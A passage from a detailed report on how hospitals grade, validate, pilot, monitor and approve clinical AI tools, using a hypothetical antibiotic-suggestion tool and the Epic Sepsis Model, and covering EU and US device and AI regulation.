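Two people who grade the same tool should assign it the same tier, and higher tiers should contain the tools that would do more harm without extra scrutiny. Neither scheme comes with published results on either point. CHAI says its members "stress-tested" its grading tool on realistic cases such as patient scheduling and ambient scribes, neither of which recommends treatment, but it reports no figures for agreement between raters or for later harm. Kumar and colleagues analysed no data, but suggest that a fall in AI-related adverse events would be one sign that their wider framework works.

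*Streamlining IRB review of AI human subjects research (AIHSR)* discusses a pilot of extra questions about AI for research ethics boards. The paper criticises the pilot for recording whether reviewers found projects easier to assess, but not whether their decisions changed or whether the questions protected participants better. Hospital staff could likewise find a risk form convenient and still grade tools badly with it.

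A hospital could easily measure how consistently its risk tiers are assigned by having two people separately grade 30 past requests and comparing the results using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. Ferreira and Rosa (2026) reached a kappa of 0.78 when they independently screened 5,520 records in the literature search for *Large language models in healthcare*. A much lower figure for the hospital's tiers would mean that a tool's review route depended partly on who graded it.

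Later harm is harder to study, because a tool's tier affects the outcome. If strict review works, high-tier tools may cause no more incidents than low-tier ones, which would make even accurate grading look useless. A fairer test would use tools that hospitals released before they had tiers. People who hadn't seen the incident reports could grade those tools now, and the hospitals could then check whether the high-risk ones had caused more harm.

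### When a promise of review lowers the grade

CHAI's human-in-the-loop modifier is low if a relevant expert always reviews the output before anyone acts on it. When the tool is graded, though, that review is usually only a plan on the sponsor's form. The example tool has three high ratings, one short of a full committee review at the hospital that requires four, and it would have the fourth if no doctor reviewed its suggestions. By promising that review, the sponsor avoids the committee, which is best placed to ask whether doctors will have time to review the suggestions properly.

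Version 3 seems to keep this feature. It includes a modifier called Decision Autonomy, and Heldenberg explains that the rating in CHAI's scheduling example stays low because a person confirms each appointment.

Other schemes have the same problem. Ferreira and Rosa divide uses of language models into three tiers. Tier 2 includes drafts for decision support that require human sign-off, while Tier 3 covers systems that influence diagnosis or treatment. The example tool fits both descriptions, and the sign-off requirement doesn't distinguish them because it applies to Tier 3 as well. Clinician review also affects grading in *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance*, which places a patient-messaging tool in its middle category partly because clinicians don't routinely review what it sends.

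It makes sense to count human review, because a tool that prescribes on its own is more dangerous than one that advises a doctor, and a scheme that ignored the difference would give sponsors no reason to build in a check. Wells and colleagues therefore ask reviewers to consider workflows that reduce risk when they weigh a tool's benefits against its harms. The circularity matters most where a hospital averages the ratings or counts the high ones, and less where one high rating triggers a deeper review, since a low rating for human review can't cancel the others.

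A rule that suggestions are "always reviewed" doesn't ensure that they are reviewed well. A doctor who accepts 20 suggestions in a minute still complies. The EU's data protection supervisor, EDPS (2025), sets a higher standard, defining meaningful oversight as active involvement that improves the quality of decisions and is more than a procedural formality. A hospital can't tell from an intake form whether its doctors will meet that standard.

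It is best to grade the harm as if nobody checked the tool's output, and then record human review as a safeguard with its own evidence. Risk managers call the risk before safeguards inherent risk and the risk that remains after them residual risk. Allen, Wilkinson and Savulescu (2025), in *When Is It Safe to Introduce an AI System Into Healthcare?*, follow roughly this order. They classify a system as minimal, moderate or high risk, and the class determines how much human oversight it needs. However, they let hospitals deal with foreseeable failures before grading, so a promised safeguard could still influence the grade.

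For the example tool, the inherent risk is 8 unsafe suggestions a day, and the tier should reflect that figure. Suppose the hospital mixes 40 unsafe suggestions into a realistic set of cases, and its doctors catch 36 of them. A catch rate of 90% would let 0.8 unsafe suggestions through each day. With only 40 unsafe suggestions tested, the true rate could plausibly be from 76% to 97% (a 95% confidence interval), so between 0.2 and 1.9 a day could get through. The committee can discuss whether that risk is acceptable. If the sponsor has no such evidence, the committee should assume for now that the doctors catch no unsafe suggestions.

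This method can put almost every treatment tool in the top tier, which makes the tier less useful for setting priorities. The hospital can still rank tools within the tier by how quickly harm occurs and whether staff can reverse it. If good evidence later shows that human review of a tool works, the hospital can also reduce requirements, such as the frequency of audits, without changing the tool's tier.

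### When to grade a tool again

A tool's risk tier, like its release, covers only the stated version and use. *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* recommends validating a model again after any material update. For a treatment tool, a hospital could define "material" as any change to the model, the fields it reads, the drugs it can suggest or the threshold at which it makes a suggestion. The contract would need to require the vendor to announce such changes in advance, because staff may not notice them on the screen.

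*ONRAMP-AI-VRAR*, a protocol for AI-enabled psychotherapy in virtual reality, has practitioners document a tool's score each quarter and refer the tool to a committee if any one factor rises by at least a point or the total crosses 8. The trigger on single factors is valuable because a change in one factor may not be obvious from the total. If a new version of the example tool also read scanned letters, its data sensitivity might rise from 0.5 to 0.8 and its R from 0.91 to 1.10. Since the tool was already in Tier 4, a rule triggered only by a change of tier would never apply. Somebody also has to look at the reason for a change, because the new version could find the penicillin reaction in the 70-year-old woman's letter and might well be safer for her despite its higher score.

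Using a tool on new patients can change its risk even if the software stays the same. Antibiotic doses for children usually depend on weight, so an error rate measured in adults is a poor guide to the error rate in a children's ward. On CHAI's list, patient vulnerability would rise to high, so the tool would have four high ratings and go to the full committee. UC Davis asks whether each proposed use is on-label (within the approved purpose) or off-label (outside it), terms borrowed from medicines. A hospital could treat any move to off-label use as a new request.

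A fault can do more harm when a tool is used more widely. If five hospitals of the same size used the example tool, it would make 1,000 suggestions a day, and 40 would be unsafe at the same 4% rate. The rate may differ at the other hospitals, because they may keep their records differently.

The safeguards also need monitoring, because if a hospital makes sign-off optional or stops having a pharmacist on duty at night, more of the tool's errors will reach patients even though the tool itself has not changed. A tool's use can also spread without anyone deciding that it should, as when doctors start using a ward tool in intensive care. Comparing the usage log each month with the approved wards and age groups would reveal this. Regrading the tool on a fixed date would catch some of the changes that nobody reported.

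### Language models whose users choose the use

General-purpose language models are hard to grade because the user chooses the purpose with each request. A doctor can ask the same chat assistant to shorten a letter and then to recommend an antibiotic dose. Suppose a hospital sets data sensitivity at 0.5 and operational dependency at 0.2. The letter, with a clinical impact of 0.1, has an R of 0.55 (Tier 2), while the dose, with a clinical impact of 0.9, has an R of 1.05 (Tier 4).

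Allen and colleagues accept that evidence from other fields, such as education or finance, may show what a general-purpose model can do. The hospital still has to justify each specific clinical use. It could release the assistant only for listed uses, each with its own tier. This is hard to enforce because a general assistant may well answer a dosing question even if hospital policy forbids it. Unless the hospital blocks such questions and tests the block, it should grade the assistant by the most dangerous use that staff can readily make of it.

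The hospital can check usage logs to see whether the list matches what people do. Suppose staff send 1,000 requests a day and a reviewer finds that 6 in a random sample of 200 ask for treatment advice. That is 3%, or about 30 such requests a day to a tool not released for that purpose. If the hospital bans these requests, doctors who find the advice useful may turn to their own phones, where the hospital has no log. Offering them a properly reviewed tool for the same questions is likely to work better.

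## Reviewing a tool before clinical use

The committee reviews a tool that has been placed in a high risk tier, and the sponsor must supply the material for that review. Suppose a hospital's infectious-disease department applies to use the example tool, which a vendor supplies, on the general adult wards. For each of the application's eight parts, the table gives the committee's main question and an answer that should stop the application, at least until the sponsor has a better one.

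| Part | What the committee should ask | Answer that should stop the application |
|---|---|---|
| Stated use and exclusions | Which version, which patients and which decision? Who must not use it? | "Any inpatient who may need an antibiotic" |
| Named owners | Who answers for the clinical use, and who for the software? | A department, or only the vendor |
| Evidence file | Who tested the tool, on which patients, and what did it get wrong? | One overall accuracy figure and no list of errors |
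| Local validation | How well does the tool do on this hospital's past records? | The vendor doesn't allow the test |
| Silent running | How often is it unsafe on live data, and for which patients? | A rate that could plausibly exceed the agreed maximum |
| Small pilot | Do staff catch the unsafe suggestions? | They accept most of them |
| Monitoring plan | Who will check which results, and what result leads to action? | Nobody has time set aside for it |
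| Fallback procedure | How will the wards choose antibiotics if the tool is off tonight? | Nobody has tried |

The committee reviews the application several times because it must approve the silent run and the pilot before each begins, then judge the results.

### Use, owners and evidence

The department's application might cover one version of the tool, for adults on general wards who have a suspected bacterial infection. It might exclude pregnant women, intensive care patients and anyone whose allergy field is blank. The software should enforce these exclusions wherever it can, because a doctor who admits six patients in a night won't remember them. *Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers* (Ngwu, 2026) recommends a local evidence report that states the approved population, the exclusions, the version, the data the model needs, the threshold for an output, the uncertainty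 and the extra work staff should expect. The hospital should also list prohibited uses.

The clinical owner should be a named doctor who works on the wards where the tool will be used. Joyce and colleagues say that a vendor's tool still needs a technology owner inside the hospital, and some health systems give this job to someone in IT. Without a technology owner, if the tool stops making suggestions outside working hours, nobody on site can find out why.

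UC Davis Health asks what a tool is for before it asks how accurate it is. According to Williams and colleagues, the committee asks how the sponsor will measure benefits and harms, and whether the tool's effect could be separated from the effects of other changes on the wards. If deaths from sepsis were already falling, a further fall after release would be weak evidence that the tool helped. Later the committee asks whether the model does at least as well as existing methods. For the example tool, the existing method is the hospital's antibiotic guideline, which costs almost nothing.

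The evidence file holds the vendor's studies, any premarket evidence and the known failures. Reviewers should look for shortcuts, where a model has learned to recognise the treatment instead of the disease. *Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model* (Hussein, Zink and colleagues, 2026) describes a public set of chest images in which 80% of patients with a collapsed lung already had a chest tube, the usual treatment. A model trained on those images may detect the tubes instead of the collapsed lungs. An antibiotic tool could likewise learn to repeat what the doctor has just ordered. The committee can ask the vendor which fields the tool reads and which of them staff fill in only after deciding on treatment.

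### Why vendor figures are not enough: the Epic Sepsis Model

The Epic Sepsis Model is the best-known case of a tool that performed worse in a hospital than in its maker's documents. Epic Systems, a large American supplier of patient-record software, released it in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The model scores each inpatient's sepsis risk every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score crosses a threshold. It doesn't suggest treatments, but a hospital has to check it in much the same way as tools that do.

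*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) compared the scores that Epic's model gave 27,697 Michigan Medicine patients with whether they developed sepsis, over 38,455 hospital stays. Sepsis occurred in 7% of the stays. The model's area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't, was 0.63. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Epic's documentation gave an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*.

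At the threshold Michigan used, the model flagged about 840 of the 2,552 stays with sepsis (33%) and missed about 1,710. It correctly did not flag 83% of the other stays, but it raised false alarms in about 6,100, so only 12% of the flagged stays involved sepsis. MedCity News (2021) reported that the model classified patients correctly 63% of the time, which misreads the AUC. A model that never raised an alert would have classified 93% of these stays correctly while detecting no sepsis. A committee member who sees "accuracy" in a sales document should ask which measure it refers to.

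Part of the gap came from a disagreement about what counts as sepsis. University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that one of the Michigan researchers said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong. He objected to Epic defining sepsis by billing codes alone, which he considered imprecise and not clinically meaningful. The antibiotic tool raises the same problem. If the vendor counted a suggestion as correct whenever it matched what the doctor prescribed, its figures measure agreement with doctors, who also make mistakes.

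Later studies found that the model's performance varied widely between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites external AUCs for the first version ranging from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83. The model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, according to University of Michigan IHPI's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. So a hospital that rejected the model because of Michigan's figure would also have been judging it by its results on another hospital's patients.

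In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which hospitals can adjust to their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters in four health systems that had each adjusted the model first. The researchers set the threshold in each system so that the model caught 60% of the sepsis cases it could score.

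| Health system | AUC | Threshold needed (0 to 100) | Flagged patients who had sepsis | Sepsis cases excluded for lack of an early blood count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 10% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20% |

The second version of the sepsis tool performed better than the first at every site. On the same patients, the first had AUCs of 0.65 to 0.84, and only 7% to 14% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. But a hospital like Michigan would catch far fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases if it copied Emory's threshold of 37.

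The model can't score patients reliably in their first hour without a blood count, so the researchers left out patients who met the sepsis criteria before one was available. At Michigan, this excluded 30% of sepsis cases. The model detected 60% of the rest, or about 42% of all cases, although doctors may easily recognize sepsis in many of the excluded patients. A committee should always ask how many patients a test left out and include them when calculating the detection rate.

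By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the second version, while more than 100 organisations still used the first. Hospitals often do little testing of their own. Hussein and colleagues report that about two-thirds of American hospitals with predictive models check them for accuracy and half check them for bias.

### Six months in the background

Michigan Medicine runs a new tool silently for six months between the committee's first and second reviews. The committee can also have several similar models run at once and compare them on the same patients, though it prefers to use only one in each workflow.

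In six months, the example tool would produce about 36,400 suggestions. That is long enough to show whether the data feed breaks when the laboratory changes a test code, and to include a new intake of junior doctors. The starting month also matters, because a run from April to September would miss most of the winter's pneumonia cases. If the tool is good, a six-month run also delays its benefit to patients.

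Mass General Brigham, a health system in Boston, ran the second Epic sepsis model silently for five and a half months before considering it for clinical use. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues trained the model on about 250,000 of the system's past encounters, then recorded its scores for 198,494 new ones, keeping the version and settings fixed throughout (*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, 2026). The run produced three kinds of information that a committee needs.

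The first check was accuracy, which varied with the definition of sepsis and the scores included. The AUC was 0.89 under the definition used in training, and 0.94 and 0.85 under two other accepted definitions. It fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when the researchers kept only the scores from before the doctor's first order for lactic acid, a blood test doctors use when they suspect sepsis. Some of the model's apparent accuracy therefore came from information that doctors had generated because they already suspected sepsis.

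The second was alert volume. At one candidate threshold, the model caught 82% of sepsis cases, and staff would have had to assess 8.7 patients to find one with sepsis. At the study's rates, the model would flag about 250 patients a day across nine hospitals, about 29 of whom would have sepsis. Before a hospital switches on the alerts, nurse managers can say whether their wards could cope with that workload.

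In the same run, the AUC was 0.92 for patients the emergency department sent home but 0.75 for those it admitted. Since 68% of encounters ended with discharge from the emergency department, the overall AUC of 0.89 depended heavily on people who were easy to recognise as low-risk. Results by race and ethnicity varied much less, from 0.88 to 0.92. For the example tool, the committee should ask for separate results by kidney function, age and ward, and for the patients doctors are unsure about.

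A hospital can measure a tool's accuracy more cleanly by running it silently, with its alerts hidden from doctors, than by any method available after release. Once alerts are visible, doctors respond by ordering cultures and antibiotics, and those orders are part of the usual research definition of sepsis. An alert can therefore help create the evidence that it was right. Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledge this risk in their study, which began after the model went live. They argue the effect was probably small because sepsis rates didn't change and an older alert had already been in use.

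A silent run can't show how staff will react to the tool's suggestions, because they don't see them. A doctor might accept every suggestion, ignore them all after a week, or stop opening old letters because the tool seems to have checked the record. The committee can at least compare the timestamps of suggestions and orders. If half the suggestions appear after the doctor has placed an order, the tool will be of little use however accurate it is.

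### How many suggestions experts have to check

Nobody can tell from the record alone whether an antibiotic suggestion was unsafe, so specialists have to review a sample of cases. Two specialists should judge each case separately, without knowing whether the tool or the doctor chose the drug, and a third should settle disagreements. At five minutes a case, reviewing 500 cases would take the first two about 83 hours combined.

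Suppose they find 20 unsafe suggestions among the 500, which is 4%. Another random sample would give a slightly different number, so the committee needs the range of true rates that fit the result. The Wilson interval gives that range:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate (0.04), n is the number checked (500), and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The result is 0.0435 ± 0.0175, or 2.6% to 6.1%. At 200 suggestions a day, the hypothetical tool could be making 5 to 12 unsafe ones. The simpler textbook formula, p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n), gives nearly the same answer here but fails when the experts find no errors, because the range then has zero width.

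A tool may still make unsafe suggestions even if the committee finds none in a sample. If 1% of suggestions were unsafe, a sample of 300 would still contain none about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). A clean sample of 300 therefore cannot rule out a rate of about 1%, or two unsafe suggestions every day. The upper limit after a clean sample is roughly 3 divided by the number checked, so the committee would need 3,000 clean cases to lower it to 0.1%.

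A random sample also includes too few cases from small groups to estimate precisely how often the tool's suggestions are unsafe for them. If one patient in ten has poor kidney function, 500 suggestions will include about 50 for such patients. If 6 of the 20 unsafe suggestions fall in that group, the rate there is 12%, with an interval from 6% to 24%, compared with about 3% for everyone else (14 of 450). The experts should check extra cases from groups where they expect trouble, then weight each group by its true share when they calculate the overall rate. They should also read the records of some patients for whom the tool suggested nothing, to look for omissions.

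### What error rate a committee could accept

No general figure makes sense, because the right one depends on what doctors do without the tool and on how bad the errors are. A silent run makes it easy to compare the tool with doctors, because the record contains each hidden suggestion and the drug that the doctor chose without seeing it.

If the experts judge the doctors' own orders for the same 500 patients and find 30 unsafe, or 6%, the committee can't yet conclude that the tool is safer, even though its rate is 4%. Suppose both choices were unsafe for 5 patients. Then only the doctor erred for 25 patients, and only the tool erred for 15. If the two were equally safe, a split at least this uneven would still occur by chance about 15% of the time. The committee should also look closely at the 15 cases where only the tool erred, because using the tool could introduce those errors into care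 that was previously safe.

Severe errors need a separate limit. A committee might accept some antibiotic suggestions that are broader than necessary, but none that give penicillin to an allergic patient. Random sampling can't prove that a tool never makes such an error, as the clean sample of 300 shows. The hospital therefore needs a fixed rule in the software that blocks the drug, and a test with hundreds of made-up records that mention an allergy in different places, including scanned letters.

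The committee should write down the maximum acceptable rate of unsafe suggestions before it sees the results. If it agrees with the department on 5%, the example tool doesn't pass with 20 in 500, because the true rate could be as high as 6.1%, but it hasn't clearly failed either. The department could propose to exclude patients with poor kidney function, but the remaining 14 in 450 would still have an upper limit of 5.2%. Excluding a group because it did badly in the sample also makes the remaining rate look lower than it is, so the committee should ask for a new sample. If the experts then found 31 unsafe suggestions in 1,000 new cases without kidney disease, the upper limit would be 4.4%, and the tool could go to a pilot.

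This limit is only for deciding whether the tool is safe enough to try. The rate that matters to patients is the share of final orders that are unsafe when doctors use the tool, and only a pilot can begin to measure it.

### A small pilot

In a pilot, staff on one or two wards see the tool's suggestions and may act on them, so the committee is releasing the tool on a small scale and patients need extra protection. A pharmacist could check every suggestion against the full record, including letters, before the first dose.

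Suppose the ward receives 800 suggestions in six weeks, 25 of them unsafe. The doctors reject 20 of the unsafe suggestions, and the pharmacist stops the other five. The doctors' catch rate is 80%, with an interval from 61% to 91%. This is too wide for a precise forecast but enough to rule out that the doctors accept nearly everything. The pilot should also count the safe suggestions that doctors replaced with something worse. The committee can add these to the unsafe suggestions the doctors accepted and compare the resulting rate of unsafe orders with the doctors' 6% from the silent run.

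Pilot results will probably look better than results in routine use, because the doctors have just been trained and know that somebody is checking their decisions. *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* warns that staffing and time pressure can make critical review unrealistic, so the pilot should include nights and weekends. The committee could also ask for the catch rate again after six months.

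A hospital group can extend a pilot in stages, as Johns Hopkins did with software that estimated the risk of deterioration in emergency patients with COVID-19. According to *Multisite implementation of a workflow-integrated machine learning system*, the software ran silently from 25 November 2020 and became visible in five emergency departments one after another, after 13 days in the first and 90 in the last. All clinicians had live training first. The team reported model performance, admissions, intensive care use, deaths within 24 hours and return visits within 72 hours, separately for the silent and visible periods.

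Besides being cautious, staggering the start lets analysts compare departments that could see the tool with others that couldn't in the same week. A simple before-and-after comparison would mix the effect of the software with that of the virus, because the pandemic changed from week to week. The 13 days of silent running also show how far a hospital may shorten this stage in an emergency, though few antibiotic tools would be as urgent.

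### The monitoring plan and the fallback

Sponsors tend to promise that they will monitor a tool, and the committee should ask them to calculate how often their checks would raise a false alarm or miss a real problem. Suppose the department offers to check 100 random suggestions a month and raise the alarm if 9 or more are unsafe. If the unsafe rate stayed at its original 4%, there would be a false alarm in about 2% of months. But if the rate doubled to 8%, the check would have only about a 41% chance of detecting the change in any one month. A larger sample would improve detection, as would a review triggered by other signals, such as a jump in pharmacists' queries. Ngwu's list of things to track includes missed cases, workload, data quality, differences between patient groups and version changes.

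The plan should name who reads the results and who can restrict the tool. The committee should refuse to start a pilot until the hospital has a separate procedure for pausing a live tool.

A fallback procedure tells staff how to work without the tool. For antibiotics, this is usually the written guideline, if someone still updates it. During the pilot, the department should switch the tool off for one planned shift and check whether doctors can find the guideline and prescribe on time. If they can't, the hospital already depends on a tool it hasn't formally approved.

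### Four possible decisions

The committee can approve the application, approve it with conditions, return it or refuse it. Michigan's charter allows only endorsement or deferral, so an application that lacks a document can get the same decision as one that describes a dangerous tool. Ngwu argues that the hospital should not deploy a tool if its inputs are unreliable, if it performs badly for the local population, if important risks to a group of patients remain, or if no justified clinical action follows from its output. The hospital should instead delay deployment if nobody knows who will receive the output, if staff lack the capacity to act on it, or if responsibility is spread across several teams.

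A committee will rarely give unconditional approval to a tool that recommends treatment. For the example tool, the conditions might be the exclusions already agreed and the second measurement of the catch rate. Every condition needs an owner. It also needs a date on which the approval lapses if the condition is unmet, because otherwise the approval becomes unconditional in practice once people stop following up.

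The committee should return an application when better information could change the answer, as with the first sample of 500, and state exactly what information it needs. It should refuse an application when more data wouldn't fix the problem. If the vendor won't disclose which version is running, for example, another 1,000 checked cases won't help, because they may come from a version the vendor has since replaced. When the committee refuses an application, its written reasons should include what would have to change before the sponsor applies again.

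Some of these decisions could follow fixed rules. *AEGIS*, a proposed system for governing medical AI that changes over time, compares each new version with minimum performance levels and a fixed earlier standard, then assigns one of four outcomes: approval, conditional approval, clinical review or rejection. In a test on sepsis models, a difference between sites led to conditional approval, and a decline from the fixed standard led to clinical review. Rules like these are fast and apply equally to every sponsor, which suits routine updates. But they apply only to what somebody has measured, and a committee also has to consider whether the night staff will read the suggestions.

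### What review programmes have published

Hospitals have published far more about how they review AI tools than about the results. *A global log for medical AI* cites several evaluation frameworks, including OPTICA, FUTURE-AI and Stanford's FURM (fair, useful and reliable models). *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) reports that the literature describes few real implementations of AI governance and that well-known frameworks lack data from working programmes. That paper presents its own programme as an exception, so it may overstate the gap, but the published figures from hospitals support the point.

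Duke Health has one of the longest-running review programmes. *A framework for the oversight and local deployment of safe and high-quality prediction models* (Bedoya, Economou-Zavlanos and colleagues, 2022) describes its Algorithm-Based Clinical Decision Support (ABCDS) Oversight, a group that reviews, approves and manages prediction models for patient care. Models pass through four phases with checkpoints between them. *Strategies for mitigating artificial intelligence bias in healthcare* explains that the first phase includes tests on past data and a later one is a silent evaluation on live data. The programme covered 52 models when the 2022 paper appeared, which shows that a hospital can apply the method widely, but this figure does not measure how many models Duke changed or refused.

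UC Davis gives more detail about its decisions. Its committee evaluated 20 models and approved 14, some on the condition that a pilot succeeded. It stopped evaluating one proposal because the people affected didn't agree on it, and withdrew one model because of doubts about the fairness of the data it used. Neither case involved a model that failed an accuracy test. UC Davis doesn't report what happened to four or five others. Wisconsin stopped one tool before it reached patients and CommonSpirit rejected 17, so committees do refuse tools, but these counts don't show whether the refused tools would have done harm or whether review improved the approved ones.

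Measured review times are even scarcer. Intermountain's 30 days is a target. At Michigan, a new tool that goes through the full background run takes at least six months to reach patients, plus the wait for a meeting before and after the run. A useful report would give the median time from intake to decision and count the days spent waiting for a meeting separately from the days spent collecting data, since only collecting data makes the tool safer.

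No study so far appears to link committee review to patient outcomes. Even the evidence on the Epic Sepsis Model does not extend to outcomes. Wong, Currey and colleagues say their study could not measure an effect on deaths, and the Boston team kept its scores hidden, so they could not have changed anyone's care. To credit a committee with better outcomes, researchers would have to show that its review changed which tools patients encountered, or how staff used them, and that the change helped patients. A hospital group about to introduce such reviews could start them at its hospitals in random order and compare the share of unsafe orders. Deaths caused by a single tool are probably too rare for that comparison to detect.

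## What conformity assessment settles and what it leaves to the hospital

Someone outside the hospital may already have examined a tool before the committee receives the application. In the EU, makers of medical devices must complete a conformity assessment before selling them, and in the United States some software needs premarket review by FDA. A vendor that has passed either may tell the committee there is little left to check. The table compares that earlier review with tool release.

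| Question | Conformity assessment or premarket review | Tool release |
|---|---|---|
| Who assesses? | The maker itself, FDA, or a notified body (an independent assessor that an EU country has authorised) | The hospital's AI governance committee |
| What do they assess? | A product, for the purpose its maker states | That product with this hospital's records, screens and staff |
| For which patients? | Those the maker names, usually studied in other hospitals | Those on the wards that will use it |
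| On what evidence? | Design files, risk analysis, clinical evidence, the maker's quality system | Past records, a silent run, a pilot |
| When? | Before sale, then at audits and after major changes | Before first use, then for each new version or use |
| With what legal effect? | The maker may sell the product | Staff in this hospital may use it |
| Who answers for errors? | The maker, for defects in the product and its instructions | The hospital, for how it chose, set up and supervised the tool |

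A conformity certificate and the hospital committee's approval can't replace each other. The certificate lets the maker sell the system but doesn't oblige any hospital to buy it. If the law requires a certificate that the vendor doesn't have, the committee should go no further, even if the system did well in a silent run.

Responsibility for errors is harder to divide than the table suggests. The invented patient whose penicillin reaction appears only in a scanned letter has a complaint against the vendor if its instructions never mention that the tool ignores letters. If they do mention it, and the hospital released the tool on wards where staff often leave the allergy field blank, her complaint against the hospital is stronger. A court could hold both liable, in shares that depend on national law. The EU's revised product liability directive, which covers products that reach the market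 after 9 December 2026, counts software as a product. Under it, patients will be able to claim for a defective tool without proving that its maker was careless.

### How the EU classifies decision-support software

The EU's Medical Device Regulation (MDR) sorts devices into classes I, IIa, IIb and III, from lowest risk to highest. Under Rule 11, software that supplies information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is at least class IIa. It is class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or lead to surgery, and class III if they could cause death or irreversible harm.

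Rule 11 still applies to a tool when a doctor reviews its suggestions. Simmons & Simmons' *Software under the medical devices regulations* says the relevant part covers software that provides information "used to take decisions", which the example tool does. Read literally, the rule would put the example tool in class III, because the wrong antibiotic can kill an allergic patient. Its maker might argue for a lower class, since most wrong antibiotics do less harm. MDCG's *Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Software* (2025), from the group that represents EU countries on device rules, is meant to help with such questions but is not legally binding.

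*MDCG 2019-11* (2026), the consultancy OpenRegulatory's explanation of the guidance of that name, says that software's classification depends almost entirely on its intended purpose, which is what the maker claims it does, and not on how it works. The committee should therefore read the stated purpose first. A certificate for a tool that helps doctors look up antibiotic guidelines doesn't cover a tool that picks the drug.

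Devices in classes IIa, IIb and III all need assessment by a notified body. It audits the maker's quality system, meaning how the company designs, tests and corrects its products and handles complaints. It also examines technical files, which contain the risk analysis, the software tests and the clinical evidence. For class III it examines the file of every product, but for IIa and IIb it may examine only a sample of the maker's range, so a hospital can ask whether the notified body examined the file for the tool being bought. A certificate lasts up to five years, and the notified body audits the maker at least once a year. It works from evidence the maker supplies and doesn't run the tool on each buyer's patient records.

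### What the AI Act asks of vendors and hospitals

An AI tool that needs assessment by a notified body under the MDR is also a high-risk system under the AI Act. *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk*, a briefing by the law firm Taylor Wessing, says this covers the vast majority of AI-enabled devices, including decision-support software. Only a narrow group of devices that manufacturers can certify themselves, such as some class I products, may fall outside the high-risk category. The Act divides duties between the provider, normally the vendor, and the deployer, here the hospital.

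| Subject | Vendor, as provider | Hospital, as deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Human oversight | Builds in ways for people to understand, reject and stop the tool | Assigns people with the competence, training, authority and support to oversee it |
| Data | Trains and tests the model on suitable data | Keeps the data it feeds in relevant and representative, as far as it controls them |
| Instructions | States the purpose, accuracy and known limits | Uses the tool as the instructions say |
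| Records | Makes the tool log events automatically | Keeps the logs it controls for at least six months |
| Proof before sale | Completes the conformity assessment | None, unless the hospital becomes the provider |

A vendor can't do the hospital's part of human oversight. It can add a reject button and a notice that the allergy status is unknown, but those do little to help a doctor who has 20 suggestions to clear before a ward round. The Act doesn't limit how many suggestions one person may oversee, so the committee has to set its own limit. The vendor and the hospital also share control over missing allergy data, because the vendor decides how the tool handles a blank field and the hospital decides whether staff fill it in.

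None of the duties in the table applies to medical devices yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI and in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 August 2028. Guides written before the regulation give 2 August 2027. The postponement covers deployers as well as providers, so a hospital's duty to designate competent overseers also starts in 2028. Hospitals must already support their staff's understanding of AI, but under the omnibus they need not guarantee any particular level of it.

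Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains that if a maker lawfully put at least one unit of a model on the market before the 2028 date, it can keep selling that model without meeting the new obligations until the design changes significantly. In 2029 a ward could therefore be using two similar tools, only one of which has passed an assessment under the AI Act. The rule also gives makers a reason to put off improvements that an older model needs. Systems meant for public authorities have a separate deadline, which may matter to public hospitals.

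Device makers had wanted to deal with the MDR alone. *AI Act deal lands* (2026), from the trade association MedTech Europe, objects that some industrial AI was exempted but medical devices were not. The omnibus moved only machinery to a separate regime. For devices, a single conformity assessment will cover both laws, and by 2 August 2027 the Commission must specify where AI Act duties can be reduced because the MDR already gives equal protection. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would go further. According to Taylor Wessing, it would make the device rules the main framework and apply the AI Act to devices only to a limited extent. A hospital that signs a five-year contract now can expect the rules to change again before the contract ends.

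### Which American tools need no premarket review

In 2016 the US Congress excluded decision-support software from the legal definition of a medical device if it meets four criteria. The table applies FDA's January 2026 reading of those criteria to the example tool.

| Criterion | FDA's reading | Example tool |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from tests and monitors | One laboratory result is acceptable; hourly oxygen readings form a pattern | Meets it while it reads only coded results |
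| 2. It works from medical information | Symptoms, test results, discharge summaries, guidelines | Meets it |
| 3. It supports a health professional or makes recommendations to one | A list of options, ranked or not, qualifies; a specific directive doesn't | Meets it with a list; a single drug is doubtful |
| 4. The professional can independently review the basis for the recommendation | The use isn't urgent, and the maker explains the inputs, method and test results | Depends on the use and on the vendor's openness |

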